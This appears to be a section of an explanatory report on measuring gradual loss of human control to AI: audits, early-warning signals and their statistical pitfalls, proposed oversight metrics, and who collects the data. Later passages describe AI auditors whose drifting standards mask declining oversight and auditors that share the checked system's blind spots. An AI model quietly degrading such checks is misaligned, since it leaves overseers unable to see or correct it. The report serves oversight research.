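Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many audits a company would need. If people would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 chosen at random have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail 5%, the company would need 90.

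Finding one failure does not show that understanding has declined, because there may always have been some. But even 17 audits a quarter would usually reveal a large change. Four or more failures would occur in less than 1% of quarters if the failure rate were 5%, but in about 65% of quarters if it had risen to 25%. The auditors would have to keep their standards fixed, which might be hard if they also came to rely on AI.

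### Warning signs before an abrupt change

A trend line works well for a steady decline, but some systems change very little for years and then suddenly collapse. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his co-authors reviewed the evidence that such systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

For example, a busy December might push the share of orders that buyers read to 10 points below normal. If half of the shortfall remains after each month, it shrinks to less than a point in four months. If 90% remains, that takes 22 months. Slow recovery is also visible in ordinary records. Each month resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians call higher *autocorrelation*, and the fluctuations grow because old disturbances have not faded when new ones arrive. With random shocks of about a point each month, the typical distance from normal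 is 1.2 points when half of the shortfall remains each month and 2.3 points when 90% does.

These signals have some experimental support. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change in its food web was complete. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) reports rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate.

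Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that historical cases like these can mislead. The fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. In a city of millions, several innocent people might fit a detailed description. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that were not approaching a tipping point, and 266 out of 1,000 collapsed by chance. The usual warning signals appeared more often before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A researcher who studied only the populations that collapsed would wrongly conclude that the signals had detected an approaching tipping point.

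The same mistake is easy to make with companies. If someone studied ten firms that had lost control of their purchasing and found that their override rates had been erratic beforehand, she would still need to know how many firms with equally erratic rates had kept control. The lake experiment partly avoids this problem because the researchers chose the lake before they knew what would happen to it.

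In a second paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings show that common warning signals can have high error rates even under favourable assumptions. The results also depend on arbitrary choices, such as how many readings to average. The signals should appear only if gradual pressure is moving the system towards a tipping point, so they give no warning of a sudden outside shock, such as a new owner who automates purchasing in a week. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that people may never be able to detect transitions caused purely by chance in advance.

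Firms would also struggle to collect enough data. Each simulated record had 500 readings, and a retailer that measured once a month would need almost 42 years to collect that many.

The method is also poorly suited to detecting unnoticed transfer, because the argument is that control passes without an abrupt change. An override rate that falls by 0.1 points every month is not necessarily approaching a tipping point. Early-warning signals may be more useful for judging whether people could take control back. For instance, buyers might keep their skills only while they write enough orders by hand, and lose them quickly below that level. MIT describes a theoretical model of knowledge collapse in which a community's shared knowledge has a critical threshold of this kind. The retailer could test for slow recovery directly by switching the software off once a year and timing how long its buyers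 took to get purchasing back to normal. If that took two days one year and nine days three years later, the retailer would have reason to worry, whether or not there was a tipping point.

### What governments and researchers want to track

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for whole societies. In the economy, researchers could track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and how much money AI spends without supervision. In culture, they could track how much popular content AI creates. In politics, they could track how complex laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

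Most of these measures are ambiguous in the same way as the override rate. Laws can become more complex because of lobbying or because they address complicated problems, and they did so long before AI. The fraction of major decisions made by AI is more relevant, but someone would have to decide which decisions are major, and who made a decision when a manager approved software's proposal. Unsupervised spending is easier to define, since a company could count every dollar that left its accounts without a person's approval. That count would still miss spending that someone approved without thinking about it.

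Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track who belongs to decisive coalitions over time, and that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in these coalitions for high-stakes decisions. The requirement would be easy to check but easy to satisfy without giving people control. If a bank's rules require one person and two AI systems to agree on every large loan, every decisive coalition includes a person, but she may approve whatever the systems propose. Planting errors in the proposals to see whether she catches them would be a useful addition to such a rule.

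In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux also suggests tracking how much time people have to make decisions and how many tasks an AI system handles. Short decision times can reveal a lack of review, since a manager who approves 90 orders in ten minutes has not read them. Taking three hours would not prove that the manager had read them, because most of that time may have gone to other things. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

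Moon and Boudreaux's most useful recommendation is probably that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, because even a perfect measure of who decides today wouldn't show this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that a rating of people's influence also leaves out how that influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a company where everyone has half as much influence as before, or one where the directors have kept all of theirs and the other staff have none.

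Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for AI companies. One of the simplest is a list of the actions that AI systems may take, with the level of human approval each requires. A company could save the list every January and see which approvals it had dropped. Other measures include how researchers spend their time, how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, and how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of staff. Computing's share of the budget would also rise if chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues stress that the measures work best in combination. If AI became more involved in important decisions while defects in its work increased, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

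Chan and colleagues consider permission lists, time records and surveys the easiest ways for companies to start tracking oversight. However, a change in most of these measures could mean either that the system has improved or that checking has weakened. Comparisons of people with and without AI, reviews of past defects and sabotage tests help to distinguish the two, but take more effort.

It is also unclear what a company should do when a measure changes. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold at which its published measures of automation would trigger limits. An AI researcher in a survey they cite objected that the more concrete such a threshold is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. This is a fair objection to any single number, but a company without a threshold can treat every new reading as acceptable.

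### Who would collect the figures

Firms have the best access to their own figures but little reason to publish bad ones. Chan and colleagues expect organisations with good results to share them voluntarily and those with weak results to leave them out or report them selectively. A retailer could also present a falling override rate as proof that its software was improving, and outsiders could not check the claim.

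Public statements are a poor substitute for measurement. *Unmitigated?* quotes Palantir, a data analysis company, as saying that AI is most effective and defensible when it assists human decision-making rather than replacing it. An investor can learn from this what the company favours, but not how many decisions its software makes.

Outsiders can still learn something from public records. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that trading records, government procurement databases and company filings could provide baselines for detecting changes caused by AI, but that nobody is using them this way. It also suggests watching job advertisements for cuts in safety staff, and company language for a move from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven". The second sign seems weak, since a company can change its wording without changing who makes decisions. The paper concedes that some of the most informative evidence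 is available only to people with privileged access.

Governments could obtain that evidence through confidential reporting, which Chan and colleagues recommend, and might publish only industry totals. Pooling the data would help protect confidentiality and also reveal a slow shift sooner. If 100 retailers each audited 500 orders a month and their override rates all fell by 0.1 points a month, the combined figures would reveal the decline in about six months instead of 27. But the totals would hide a single firm whose rate was falling much faster than the rest. A regulator would also have to make every firm count overrides in the same way, or changes in definitions could look like changes in control.

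Embedded auditors could check the details that industry totals leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit embedded auditors, and Bodkin and colleagues want these auditors to run comprehension audits. A retailer has made no comparable promise and would probably admit outside auditors only if a regulator, lender or insurer required it.

### When AI does the measuring

AI could make all this measurement much cheaper. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems keep extensive records of their work, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. An AI auditor might read 5,000 orders a month for less than it costs to have a person read 500. The larger sample would cut the time needed to detect the decline from 27 months to 12.

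More data does not help if the auditor's own standards change. Suppose the retailer replaces its AI auditor with a newer version every month, and each version counts slightly more trivial edits as overrides than the last. If this adds 0.1 points a month to the measured override rate, it exactly cancels the real decline, and the rate looks steady no matter how many orders the auditor reads. The retailer could detect this by having every new version re-mark the same 500 old orders that people had already marked.

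An AI auditor may also miss the same mistakes as the system it checks. If one auditor misses 10% of the purchasing software's mistakes, adding a second that also misses 10%, independently of the first, would reduce the share that gets through to 1%, while adding a copy of the first might leave it at 10%. People therefore need to check some randomly chosen orders themselves, including orders that no AI system has flagged.

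This kind of measurement may become difficult in the companies that most need it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who said staff had no real choice but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read what the first had produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or two generations of models earlier. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors use AI to prepare, but require them to conduct the interview and justify their conclusions from their own understanding. An auditor who couldn't do that would depend on AI to understand the work, as the staff she was auditing did.
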